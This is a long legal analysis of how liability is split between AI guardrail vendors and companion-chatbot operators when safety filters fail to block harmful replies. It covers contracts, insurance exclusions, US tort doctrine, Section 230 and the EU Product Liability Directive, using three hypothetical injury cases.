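Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment works very differently. Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain intellectual-property claims over what its AI produces, as long as they have taken specified precautions. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the precautions. For a writing assistant built on its Azure OpenAI service, the customer must:

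- include a standing instruction that tells the model to avoid copyright infringement
- test the product for copied material, deal with any significant problem, and keep a report of the results
- set the filters for protected text and for jailbreaks (attempts to get around the model's rules) to block what they find

A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it must prove that it met these conditions and hand over the report. The text filter must block copied passages, not just label them. For computer code, labelling is enough if the customer obeys the licence that the filter cites. The commitment doesn't cover text that an app shows before the filter has finished if the filter later flags it as protected. When Microsoft adds a requirement for existing services, customers get six months to comply.

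Who pays therefore depends on the settings. An operator that left the text filter in its labelling mode, much as the companion app's operator left its guardrail in Detect mode, would lose its cover. If the filter was set to block but failed to recognise a copied passage, the operator would keep its cover and Microsoft would pay for the filter's mistake. Microsoft also lists the precautions it requires, so the operator doesn't have to guess them. Under Guardrails AI's terms, by contrast, the operator pays however carefully it configured the product.

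The commitment also burdens the customer, which might have trouble proving its case if it ran every test but lost the report. Still, the risk of losing cover gives a small company a good reason to test its product and keep the results, which it might not do otherwise.

According to *Spotlight on agentic AI liability*, a guide to AI agent contracts by the law firm Bristows, suppliers' indemnities tend to come with many caveats and to cover specific issues such as intellectual property, not the wider damage an agent might do.

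One probable reason is that a filter can find a copied passage in the text itself. The number that the companion gave the woman was dangerous only because of what she had said earlier. Whether a message injures someone can also depend on the reader's age, state of mind and access to help, so a vendor would find it much harder to list settings that would make a companion app safe.

Covering claims could also be expensive for vendors. A $5 million claim equals 83 years of the operator's fees. If one customer in 1,000 faced such a claim each year, covering them all would cost $5,000 per customer, or about 8% of the fee. At one in 100, it would cost $50,000, or 83% of the fee. Vendors this young probably don't have enough claims history to know which rate is closer to the truth. A single faulty update could also produce claims from many customers at once, so the average might be a poor guide.

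Some suppliers deal with the risk of injury by forbidding dangerous uses. In its terms for services that connect physical devices to the internet, AWS prohibits any use in which a failure could lead to bodily injury or death. A guardrail vendor could hardly apply that rule to makers of companion apps, who are paying it partly to prevent injury.

A vendor could offer more limited cover, such as for injury claims up to ten times the annual fee ($600,000 in the example), to customers that send it whole conversations, run its self-harm detector in blocking mode and keep their test results. The woman's operator would still bear most of the $5 million. But the vendor would lose ten times as much from its mistake as under a cap of one year's fees, so it would have a stronger reason to prevent the next one.

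### Should the party in control pay?

Microsoft's commitment comes close to a principle that lawyers recommend for AI contracts in general. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a blog post by the law firm Morgan Lewis, argues that risk should sit with the party "best positioned to understand, control, and mitigate it". The post is about vendors that use AI to produce work such as code or reports. A vendor that delivers code with a security flaw should be liable, but the customer should bear the risk if it alters the code without testing it again.

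Applied to guardrails, this would make the operator pay for the missing rule in the boy's case and the trial setting in the man's case. The vendor would pay in the woman's case, where its software misjudged a message that the policy clearly banned. Under most of the standard terms above, the operator would bear nearly all the cost in all three cases.

Morgan Lewis's proposal would still limit the vendor's liability. Ordinary defects could stay under the general cap, with correction as the first remedy, while particular risks could have higher caps. The vendor wouldn't pay if the customer had skipped an agreed safeguard. The firm warns that a vendor responsible for every consequence would become an insurer of decisions it can't control. It also acknowledges that broad disclaimers remain common for standardised AI products, a category that includes most guardrails.

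One objection is that a small operator controls settings it can't judge. A company with three employees can choose a threshold but may not know which messages about self-harm that threshold will miss. OpenAI has found that even experienced teams struggle to write precise rules. The operator usually can't inspect how the classifier labels messages, either.

This reply is consistent with Morgan Lewis' wording, which includes understanding as well as control. A vendor that serves dozens of companion apps may understand the dangers of romantic roleplay far better than a customer launching its first. That is a reason for the vendor to share the cost of a missing rule, at least if it knew about the danger and didn't tell the customer.

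But the operator should still bear some responsibility. It chose to offer an artificial friend to strangers, including children, and it earns money from them. If it can't judge the risk, it can pay for advice or delay the launch. If small companies had less responsibility because they knew less, users of small apps would have less protection than users of large ones, and companies would have a reason to stay ignorant.

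### Will an insurer pay instead?

An operator facing a $5 million claim would normally turn to its insurer. In the United States, the usual policy for injuries to other people is commercial general liability insurance. Until recently, few insurers mentioned AI in their policies. *End Silent AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes how insurers now address AI explicitly, more often to exclude it than to cover it.

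In January 2026 ISO, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The most relevant form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", a trade association of independent insurance agents, gives the definition of generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data that can create "content or responses".

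A companion chatbot clearly fits that definition. A guardrail that writes out its reasoning probably does too, and an insurer could argue that even a score alone is a "response". The guardrail vendor may therefore have the same gap in its insurance coverage as the operator.

Insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Regulators have rarely objected. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports an approval rate of just over 41% and a rejection rate below 1%, so most of the remaining filings were presumably still pending. The definitions in these exclusions don't distinguish between a company's own AI and a service it buys, so an operator that built none of its AI could still lose its cover.

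Some insurers go further with "absolute" exclusions, which Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* describes as removing all cover if the use or development of AI is involved. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies and that most clients haven't checked theirs. A think tank has warned that claims could also end up in dispute if a policy doesn't mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

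The ISO exclusions apply to losses "arising out of" generative AI, and *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes over coverage. The woman's operator might argue that her injury arose from a failure of ordinary safety software, but that argument would be hard to win because an AI wrote the number she acted on. The man's operator could argue more plausibly that the cause was an employee who forgot to change a setting, but an AI wrote the instructions in his case too.

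John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said broad AI exclusions in insurance policies could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). According to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, some British insurers are writing AI cover into their main commercial policies, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions.

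These exclusions also weaken the indemnities that customers give vendors. White Circle requires customers to cover claims based on their policies, but its standard terms don't require them to carry insurance that would pay for such a claim. If the companion app's insurer refuses to pay, the vendor and the woman with the $5 million judgment against the operator can collect only from the operator's own money.

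## Can an injured person hold the vendor liable in the United States?

Someone who can't collect from the operator might next sue the company whose guardrail let the message through. No American court appears to have ruled on whether a guardrail vendor is liable for such a message, so a lawyer would have to argue from cases about safety inspections, machine parts and stolen data. Under those cases, the woman who asked "how many?" has a reasonable claim against the vendor, but the man whose app was still in trial mode and the parents of the 14-year-old boy have weak ones.

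### Suing without a contract

The liability caps and disclaimers in a vendor's contract bind the operator but not the injured person, who never agreed to them. As the Supreme Court wrote in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), "It goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty."

Courts generally used to let people sue the maker of faulty goods only if they had a contract with it. New York's highest court abandoned that rule in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), and other states followed. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer and was hurt when a wooden wheel collapsed. Buick had no contract with him and had bought the wheel from another company, but the court held that Buick owed a duty of care to the people it could expect to use the car.

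The woman would therefore sue for negligence. She would have to prove that the vendor owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. Vendors tend to fight hardest over duty, because a judge who finds no duty can dismiss the case before the vendor has to hand over internal documents.

She did accept the operator's terms when she signed up, and those terms may send disputes to private arbitration. Such clauses don't always work. In the Snowflake litigation described below, one client company tried to force consumers into arbitration and lost on appeal, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL*. The boy could also try to avoid arbitration by canceling his agreement, since most states let minors cancel most of their contracts.

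### Taking on a safety job for someone else

The rule that fits a guardrail best concerns companies that agree to do safety work for another party. It appears in section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute. Under this rule, a vendor is liable to an outsider if:

- it undertook to provide a service to someone else, whether or not for pay
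- it should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect other people
- it failed to use reasonable care, and physical harm resulted
- its carelessness increased the risk, or it had taken over a duty that its customer owed to the injured person, or the harm came from somebody's reliance on its work

Courts have applied this reasoning to safety inspectors. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), an insurer had inspected a building site where a hoist later fell, killing seven workers. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the insurer, even though the insurer had no contract with the workers. Several states later passed laws to protect insurers from such claims, partly out of concern that insurers would stop inspecting. Guardrail vendors could similarly argue to legislators that liability would lead them to stop offering their services.

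In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), by contrast, the California Supreme Court rejected claims by women with breast implants against Dow Chemical, which had researched the safety of silicones for the implant maker Dow Corning. The court found Dow Chemical's role too limited and too remote from the finished product. A vendor that markets a self-harm detector to companion apps looks more like the inspector, while one that sells a general text classifier without knowing who will use it looks more like Dow Chemical.

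The woman could find the last element difficult to prove. A guardrail that misses a message usually leaves the user no worse off than having no guardrail would, so she would struggle to show that it increased her risk. Reliance is a more promising argument. If the operator cancelled plans for its own self-harm filter because it had bought this one, the vendor's mistake left her with less protection than she would otherwise have had. She would need internal evidence of that decision from the operator.

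The vendor's contract would matter even though it doesn't bind the injured person, because terms that make the operator "solely responsible" are evidence that the vendor never took over the operator's duty. A promise on the vendor's sales page to keep users safe is evidence that it did.

### A faulty part in someone else's product

The woman could also argue that the guardrail was a defective part of the companion app. Under Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the supplier of a component is liable if the component was defective and the defect caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

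A product liability claim against the vendor depends on treating its software as a product, which courts disagree about. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. But it accepted that navigation charts could be products and suggested that software might be one too if it failed to produce the result it was designed for. A guardrail's decision seems closer to a chart than to a book, because the operator's app acts on it automatically.

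The nearest case to the companion app is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a companion character, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The judge also allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component supplier, because Garcia alleged that Google had substantially helped to integrate its AI models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the reasoning. Google's alleged role was also much larger than that of a company selling a filter.

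In most states, the woman would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A single wrong verdict wouldn't prove that the guardrail was defective, since every classifier makes mistakes. A good candidate for the alternative design is a guardrail that also considers the conversation, because this one judged a number without the context that made it dangerous.

Whether the alternative was reasonable depends largely on its cost. Judge Learned Hand put a similar idea into a formula in a 1947 negligence case about a barge. Under his formula, failing to take a precaution is careless if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

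At a cent per check, rechecking all of an app's million daily replies in the context of the whole conversation would cost $3.65 million a year. Rechecking only the 1% that follow a mention of suicide or self-harm would cost $36,500. If this smaller recheck would prevent a $5 million injury, it's worth buying when the chance of that injury is above 0.73% a year. The chance could easily be higher than that for an app with many distressed users. The vendor would reply that it offered a detector that reads conversations and the operator chose not to use it, which would shift much of the blame to the operator.

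Under the second ground, substantial participation, a vendor whose engineers choose the operator's threshold and test its policy is more exposed to liability than one that only provides access to the service. Vendors may therefore avoid giving small operators the help they most need.

### Building what the customer ordered

If the customer's policy was incomplete, the vendor would argue that it supplied what the customer ordered. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, calls this the "contract specification defense" in an overview of AI vendors' liability. According to the commentary on section 404 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a contractor doesn't have to judge the customer's plans and isn't liable if they turn out to be unsafe, unless the plans are so obviously bad that a competent contractor would see a grave danger.

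A builder who follows a customer's bad drawing may escape liability under this defence, but it doesn't cover mistakes in carrying out the customer's instructions. It would therefore not help the vendor in the woman's case, where the policy banned the reply and the software misclassified it.

The boy's case depends on the exception for obvious danger. A vendor that knew its customer was a companion app used by teenagers, and that most similar customers had a rule about romance with minors, would have trouble claiming that the omission looked harmless. But perhaps nobody at the vendor ever read the policy, since software can accept one in seconds, whereas a contractor has to study a drawing to build from it. Courts would have to decide whether a competent vendor reads its customers' policies, and none appears to have done so.

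Some states are stricter. In *Michalko v. Cooke Color & Chemical* (1982), a company had rebuilt a factory press to the owner's plans without a safety device, and the press injured a worker. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that following the plans did not excuse the company. A missing rule in a policy is quite like a missing safety device on a press, although the danger of the press is more obvious.

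The defence also weakens as the vendor contributes more of the policy. If the vendor's AI assistant drafted the rule, the vendor would partly be relying on its own specification. The IAPP advises vendors to record exactly what the client specified and what each side contributed later, and to be cautious about offering options that would let a customer break the law.

### Does Section 230 protect a filter that fails?

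Vendors may have a defence that inspectors and machine builders lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post, also protects companies that supply filters. Under Section 230(c)(2)(B), a provider of an "interactive computer service" is not liable for "any action taken to enable or make available" the technical means of restricting access to objectionable material.

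In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), Zango sued the security company Kaspersky for interference with its business after Kaspersky's software blocked Zango's programs, which displayed advertising on people's computers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for Kaspersky. It held that Kaspersky counted as an interactive computer service because its customers' software fetched updates from its servers. By that reasoning, a guardrail that runs on the vendor's servers probably qualifies, but a model that the operator downloads and runs without the vendor may not.

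The same court limited this immunity in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019). Malwarebytes had labelled a competitor's programs as potentially unwanted and blocked them. The judges held, by two votes to one, that the immunity doesn't cover blocking a competitor to suppress competition. This exception is unlikely to affect a vendor that blocks harmful content for ordinary safety reasons.

Zango and Enigma both complained that a filter had blocked too much, so neither decision covers the woman's complaint that a filter blocked too little. The vendor could argue that supplying a guardrail is an "action taken" to make filtering available, and that she is suing over how well it did so. It could add that Congress wanted to encourage filtering, and that companies would be reluctant to sell filters if every miss could lead to a lawsuit.

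She would answer that the law protects companies for restricting access, and this vendor failed to restrict it. Immunity for a filter that doesn't work also gives vendors no reason to improve it. Her reading seems better, since the provision is meant to help people block material and she isn't objecting to any blocking. But the wording leaves room for the vendor's argument, and a judge could accept it.

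The vendor could also try the better-known part of the law, Section 230(c)(1), under which a service can't be treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The operator would have difficulty using this defence, because its own product generated the message. But the guardrail vendor received the message from someone else, and a claim that it should have blocked the message resembles a claim against a publisher. The woman could rely on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue after a fatal car crash because of the design of an app feature that displayed a user's speed. The court held that the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product, not as a publisher.

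### When the customers controlled the locks

Lawsuits about stolen data have most often raised the question of what a vendor owes its customers' customers. Snowflake stores data for other companies. Between about April and June 2024, a thief allegedly took the personal information of more than 500 million people from the accounts of Snowflake's clients, including AT&T and Ticketmaster, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*.

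Snowflake's clients controlled how their own staff logged in. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that the consumers who sued argued that the clients could have prevented the thefts by using multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The clients' alleged failure resembles that of an operator that doesn't use an available safety setting. The consumers sued both Snowflake and its clients, arguing that they were jointly responsible under a "shared responsibility" model of security.

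In October 2025 Judge Brian Morris allowed much of the litigation to continue against both Snowflake and its clients. Snowflake, Ticketmaster and LendingTree could not get the negligence claims against them dismissed or sent to arbitration, according to Grande (2025), in *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach*. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reports that parents and students from Los Angeles, whose school district had stored data with Snowflake, could also continue with negligence and consumer-protection claims.

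*Cybersecurity Related Securities Suit Hits Cloud Data Storage Company* (The D&O Diary, 2026) describes a May 2026 shareholder lawsuit against Snowflake. According to the lawsuit, a judge rejected Snowflake's argument that it had no duty to protect its clients' customers. The shareholders also allege that Snowflake's systems made it harder for clients to adopt some security measures, even as the company called clients solely responsible for security. If that is true, the clients had less control than it seemed. A guardrail vendor with a confusing threshold label or a hard-to-find enforcement switch could face a similar allegation.

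A related case has a clearer test for duty. Accellion sold file-transfer software, and people whose data passed through it sued after a breach. In October 2024 a federal judge in California let their negligence claim proceed after considering four factors, according to the legal blog Inside Class Actions: whether the injured people depended on the vendor, whether the vendor had control, whether the duty would extend to a limited group, and whether the vendor benefited commercially.

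A guardrail vendor benefits commercially from its customers' users, who are a limited group. They depend on the vendor because they can't inspect the filter and may not know it exists. The case for control is weaker, because the vendor controls how its classifier judges a message, but the operator controls the policy and the enforcement setting. The woman has the best claim of the three under this test, because her injury came from the part the vendor controlled.

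Judges have reached similar results for contractors that work closely with a client's systems. The IAPP describes a ruling that Accenture owed an independent duty to guests of the hotel company Marriott, largely because Accenture had helped implement and maintain the security systems that failed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026), a federal judge in California allowed negligence claims against Movate to proceed in March 2026 over a breach of the education platform PowerSchool that exposed the personal information of nearly 50 million students and teachers.

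These were all early rulings, in which the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Later developments have been less encouraging for injured people. Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025) reports that two of Snowflake's clients, Advance Auto Parts and Neiman Marcus, agreed to pay $10 million and $3.5 million. Two months later, Judge Morris permanently dismissed those plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake at both sides' joint request. In the Accellion case, the judge limited the class action to nominal damages, a token sum, and later refused to expand it, according to Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit*.

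Courts are generally more willing to find a duty to prevent physical injury than a duty to prevent financial loss, which gives the woman an advantage over the consumers. But her claim is harder in another respect, because Snowflake was storing the data that the thief took, whereas a guardrail vendor only checks a message generated by someone else's product.

Ticketmaster also failed to keep its investigation of the breach from the consumers, according to Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL*. The woman would need similar records, such as the guardrail's score for the number and any earlier complaints about short replies.

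### The landlord's criteria and the employer's rejections

Two discrimination cases deal more directly with software that applies a customer's rules. CoreLogic sold landlords a service called CrimSAFE, which searched for applicants' criminal records and reported those that met criteria each landlord had chosen. Carmen Arroyo applied to have her disabled son Mikhail move in with her, and the landlord refused after a CrimSAFE report. According to the trial decision, *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, 2023), the leasing staff didn't tell her why and sent her to the screening company for the report. The landlord later accepted Mikhail.

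Arroyo and a housing group sued CoreLogic under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. In 2019 the trial court rejected CoreLogic's argument that it could not be liable because landlords alone set the criteria. Commentators, including the IAPP, took this as a sign that vendors were losing their traditional protection. But after a trial, the same court ruled for CoreLogic on the housing claims.

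The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld that result on February 20, 2026. It disagreed with the trial court's view that the Act excludes certain types of defendant, but agreed that CoreLogic had not caused the denial, according to MLex's *CoreLogic beats US claims over algorithmic report on appeal* (2026). Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog's *No disparate impact liability against third-party criminal screening company servicing apartment building* (2026) explains that supplying a report that highlighted the criminal record was not enough. Orrick's *Second Circuit finds no Fair Housing Act liability* (2026) reports that the court also reversed a separate ruling under the federal consumer reporting law.

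Guardrail vendors can cite this decision in their defense. Check Point's service also reports a result and leaves the operator's app to act on it. If the report is accurate and the operator ignores it, the vendor can argue that the operator caused the harm, just as the landlord caused the denial. That argument is much weaker if the report is wrong. An app that receives "safe" will send the message, so the false verdict is a direct cause of the injury. The ruling also interprets a housing statute and doesn't bind a state court in a negligence case.

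By contrast, *Mobley v. Workday* supports holding vendors liable. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin in California held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as he alleged, they had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to its software. She stressed that the software allegedly did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically.

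In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which lets other rejected applicants aged 40 or over join. Neither decision determined whether Workday's software discriminated.

The two cases suggest that a vendor's risk of liability grows with how much judgment its software exercises. A guardrail that blocks a list of words supplied by the operator is like CrimSAFE. One that uses the vendor's own definition to decide what counts as "encouraging self-harm" is more like the software Mobley described. A classifier that reads the operator's policy falls in between, because the operator writes the rule but the model interprets it.

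### Laws that name the operator

New laws on companion chatbots put their duties on the operator. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines an operator as someone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring people in danger to crisis services. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

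People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York also requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts, but leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. Neither law imposes duties on a guardrail vendor just for supplying the filter.

Laws such as SB 243 may still help someone who wants to sue a vendor. Under section 324A, a vendor can be liable if it took over a duty that its customer, the operator, owed to the injured person. SB 243 makes it easier to show that the operator had such a duty. If the operator's published protocol consists mainly of the vendor's self-harm detector, the injured person can argue that the vendor agreed to perform part of that duty. No court appears to have considered this argument.

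Another California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, applies more widely. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That would prevent an operator from using this defense for its companion character, or a vendor for its classifier. Both could still dispute whether they were careless and whether someone else was also at fault.

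Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings. Companies that deploy AI would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also prevent developers from unreasonably limiting liability in their contracts with those companies.

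Under the bill, a guardrail built on a trained classifier would probably count as an AI system, which would make its vendor a developer. It's less clear how the bill would treat an operator that wrote a bad policy, because adding rules as the vendor instructs doesn't look much like modifying or misusing the product. Unless Congress passes this bill or a similar one, the vendor's liability will depend mostly on state law and could vary by state.

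### The woman, the man and the boy

Under well-settled law, the woman can sue the vendor without a contract, and the vendor's liability cap doesn't bind her. The rest of her case is inference. A court following the Accellion reasoning could find a duty, and the vendor can't blame the operator's policy, because the policy was correct. She would still have to show that the guardrail's failure to read the conversation was careless, and overcome Section 230. The vendor would also argue that she chose to take the medicine. Courts traditionally treated suicide and attempted suicide as the person's own act, so other people weren't liable, but many now make exceptions, especially where the duty was meant to prevent self-harm.

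If she won, even a modest share of the fault could be expensive for the vendor. In a California negligence case, each defendant at fault may have to pay all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. Suppose her $5 million is $3 million for economic losses and $2 million for pain and suffering, and a jury assigns 30% of the fault to the vendor and 70% to the operator. If the operator is bankrupt, the vendor could have to pay the whole $3 million plus 30% of the $2 million, or $3.6 million.

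The man would have a good case against the operator, which had left the guardrail in trial mode. His case against the vendor would be harder, because the classifier detected the danger and the vendor had explained in its documentation that the mode blocks nothing. CoreLogic's causation argument fits these facts well. He could argue that the design was unsafe because the vendor could have made trial mode expire after 30 days or warn the operator when it detected instructions for self-harm. A record showing that the vendor had watched hundreds of dangerous detections go unenforced and said nothing would help him considerably.

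The boy's parents would face the specification defence. They would also have to show physical harm under Section 324A, and weeks of secret romance with a chatbot may cause only emotional harm. SB 243 wouldn't clearly help either, because its rules on sexual content don't cover a character that says "I love you" and asks a child to keep a secret. Their claim against the operator is stronger, since the court in *Garcia* allowed a similar complaint about an app's design to proceed. To reach the vendor, they would probably have to show that it had helped to write the policy, or that it knew children were using the app and saw that the rule was missing.

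## How does European law divide responsibility between vendor and operator?

In the European Union, the woman who asked "how many?" could win a case against the guardrail vendor without proving that it was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes companies liable for harm caused by their defective products, even if they weren't at fault. Member states must apply it from December 9, 2026. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets duties that regulators enforce, and most of the duties that could apply to a guardrail vendor don't take effect until December 2027 or later.

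### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product, whereas American courts still disagree about whether software is one. The directive's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, add that the method of supply makes no difference, so a guardrail is a product whether it runs on the vendor's servers or the operator installs it.

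Information is not a product, however. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a woman who had followed a newspaper's mistaken advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A companion app's operator could argue that its chatbot's reply was also just information. The injured user would answer that the defect was in the program that wrote and sent the reply. The operator's argument would help the vendor less, because the vendor's software gives users no advice and only helps decide which messages they receive.

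The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If an operator builds a guardrail released this way into a commercial app, the operator, not the guardrail's author, is liable for its defects. It is debatable whether OpenAI could rely on this exclusion for gpt-oss-safeguard, since it gives that model away but sells others.

The new rules cover only products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. An app launched in 2025 stays under the 1985 directive until someone substantially modifies it, and a software update can count as a substantial modification. Check Point changes its detectors daily, so a court may have to decide when many small updates add up to a new product.

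### When the maker of a component is liable

The operator is the app's manufacturer under the directive, because it developed the app or sells it under its own name. The guardrail is a component of the app. Its vendor is liable if a defect in the guardrail made the app defective and the operator built the guardrail into the app or agreed to its inclusion. The operator is liable for the same damage. The woman can sue either company or both, and can collect the full amount from either one.

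A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", they must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a smoke alarm. A self-harm detector sold to companion apps also fits the quoted description well.

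As in America, a guardrail wouldn't necessarily be defective just because it missed a single message or because a better one exists. But a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a vendor couldn't rely solely on a notice that its custom rules check one message at a time.

Manufacturers can often avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They can't use that defence if the defect came from software still under their control, including an update. A vendor is therefore liable for the result if an update stops its guardrail from recognising requests for lethal doses, even if the guardrail worked before.

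### Which harms count

The directive covers death, personal injury, and damage to private property and data. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. According to the recitals, this means damage that affects a person's general state of health and could require therapy, so ordinary distress doesn't qualify. National law determines whether victims can also recover for pain and suffering, and whether relatives who suffer as a result can claim.

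Lost money, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't by themselves make a company liable without fault. If a bank's chatbot promises a guaranteed return and the customer loses her savings, she needs another legal basis for her claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, which are liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

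### How the burden of proof can shift

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which a user who has seen only a chat window can hardly do. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the directive lets the court order the defendant to disclose what it holds, such as the guardrail's score for the number and its record of similar mistakes. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

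The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.

The most useful presumption for AI cases applies when a claimant would still find it excessively difficult to prove her case after disclosure of evidence, for instance because of technical complexity. She then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make her case hard to prove. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

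She may still have trouble finding out that the vendor exists. The directive doesn't regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit, so if she sues only the operator, she would depend on national rules to get the vendor's records. But her three-year deadline for suing the vendor doesn't start until she knows, or should know, which company it is.

### What contracts can still do

Contracts can't limit or exclude either company's liability to the injured person. National laws can't either, even by capping the amount.

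This puts the vendor at greater risk than in California. In the earlier example, a jury assigned the vendor 30% of the fault for a $5 million injury, the operator went bankrupt, and the vendor owed $3.6 million. Under the directive, a vendor liable for the same damage could owe all $5 million, although European courts often award less for pain and suffering. A court can reduce the award if the woman's own fault contributed to her injury, but it would have to decide whether a suicidal person's actions can fairly be called fault.

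Contracts matter more when one company has paid and wants the other to contribute. If the operator paid the full sum and a court put 30% of the responsibility on the vendor, the operator could seek $1.5 million from the vendor. A valid contractual cap of one year's fees would reduce that to $60,000.

The directive expressly lets a small software company and its customer agree that the customer won't seek any contribution from the company. The EU defines a small company as one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, counting the companies it is linked to. Some guardrail startups would qualify, but Amazon wouldn't. A lawyer could argue that the directive leaves larger vendors' waivers to national law, or that it bars them by expressly allowing only small companies' waivers. The first reading seems somewhat better, because Article 14 leaves claims between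 liable companies to national law.

### Is a policy an instruction?

Under Article 11(1)(f), a component maker escapes liability if it proves that the finished product's defect is attributable to that product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. This defence closely fits the situation of guardrail vendors, but the Court of Justice doesn't appear to have decided whether a policy that a customer types into a running service is an instruction.

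The usual case for this defence is a factory that orders a part to its own specification. The guardrail vendor finished its software before the customer wrote its policy, so the customer could be seen as adjusting a finished component rather than instructing its maker. The policy still resembles an instruction, though, because it specifies what the guardrail should flag and the vendor has agreed to apply it.

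The answer may not matter for a policy that the operator wrote alone, because the policy is also part of the app's design, which the defence also covers. The vendor could also argue that a guardrail isn't defective if it correctly applies an incomplete policy.

The harder cases are those in which the vendor helped to write the policy. It would be strange if a vendor could give a customer a flawed template, receive it back unchanged, and then cite it as the customer's instruction. The operator did approve the template, but the flaw came from the vendor. A sensible court would ask who introduced the flaw, with results roughly like these:

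| How the gap arose | Strength of the vendor's defence |
|---|---|
| The operator wrote the policy and left out a rule | Strong |
| The operator deleted a rule from the vendor's template | Strong |
| The vendor's assistant drafted a rule with a visible omission, and the operator approved it | Doubtful |
| The operator used the vendor's unchanged template, which lacked the rule | Weak |
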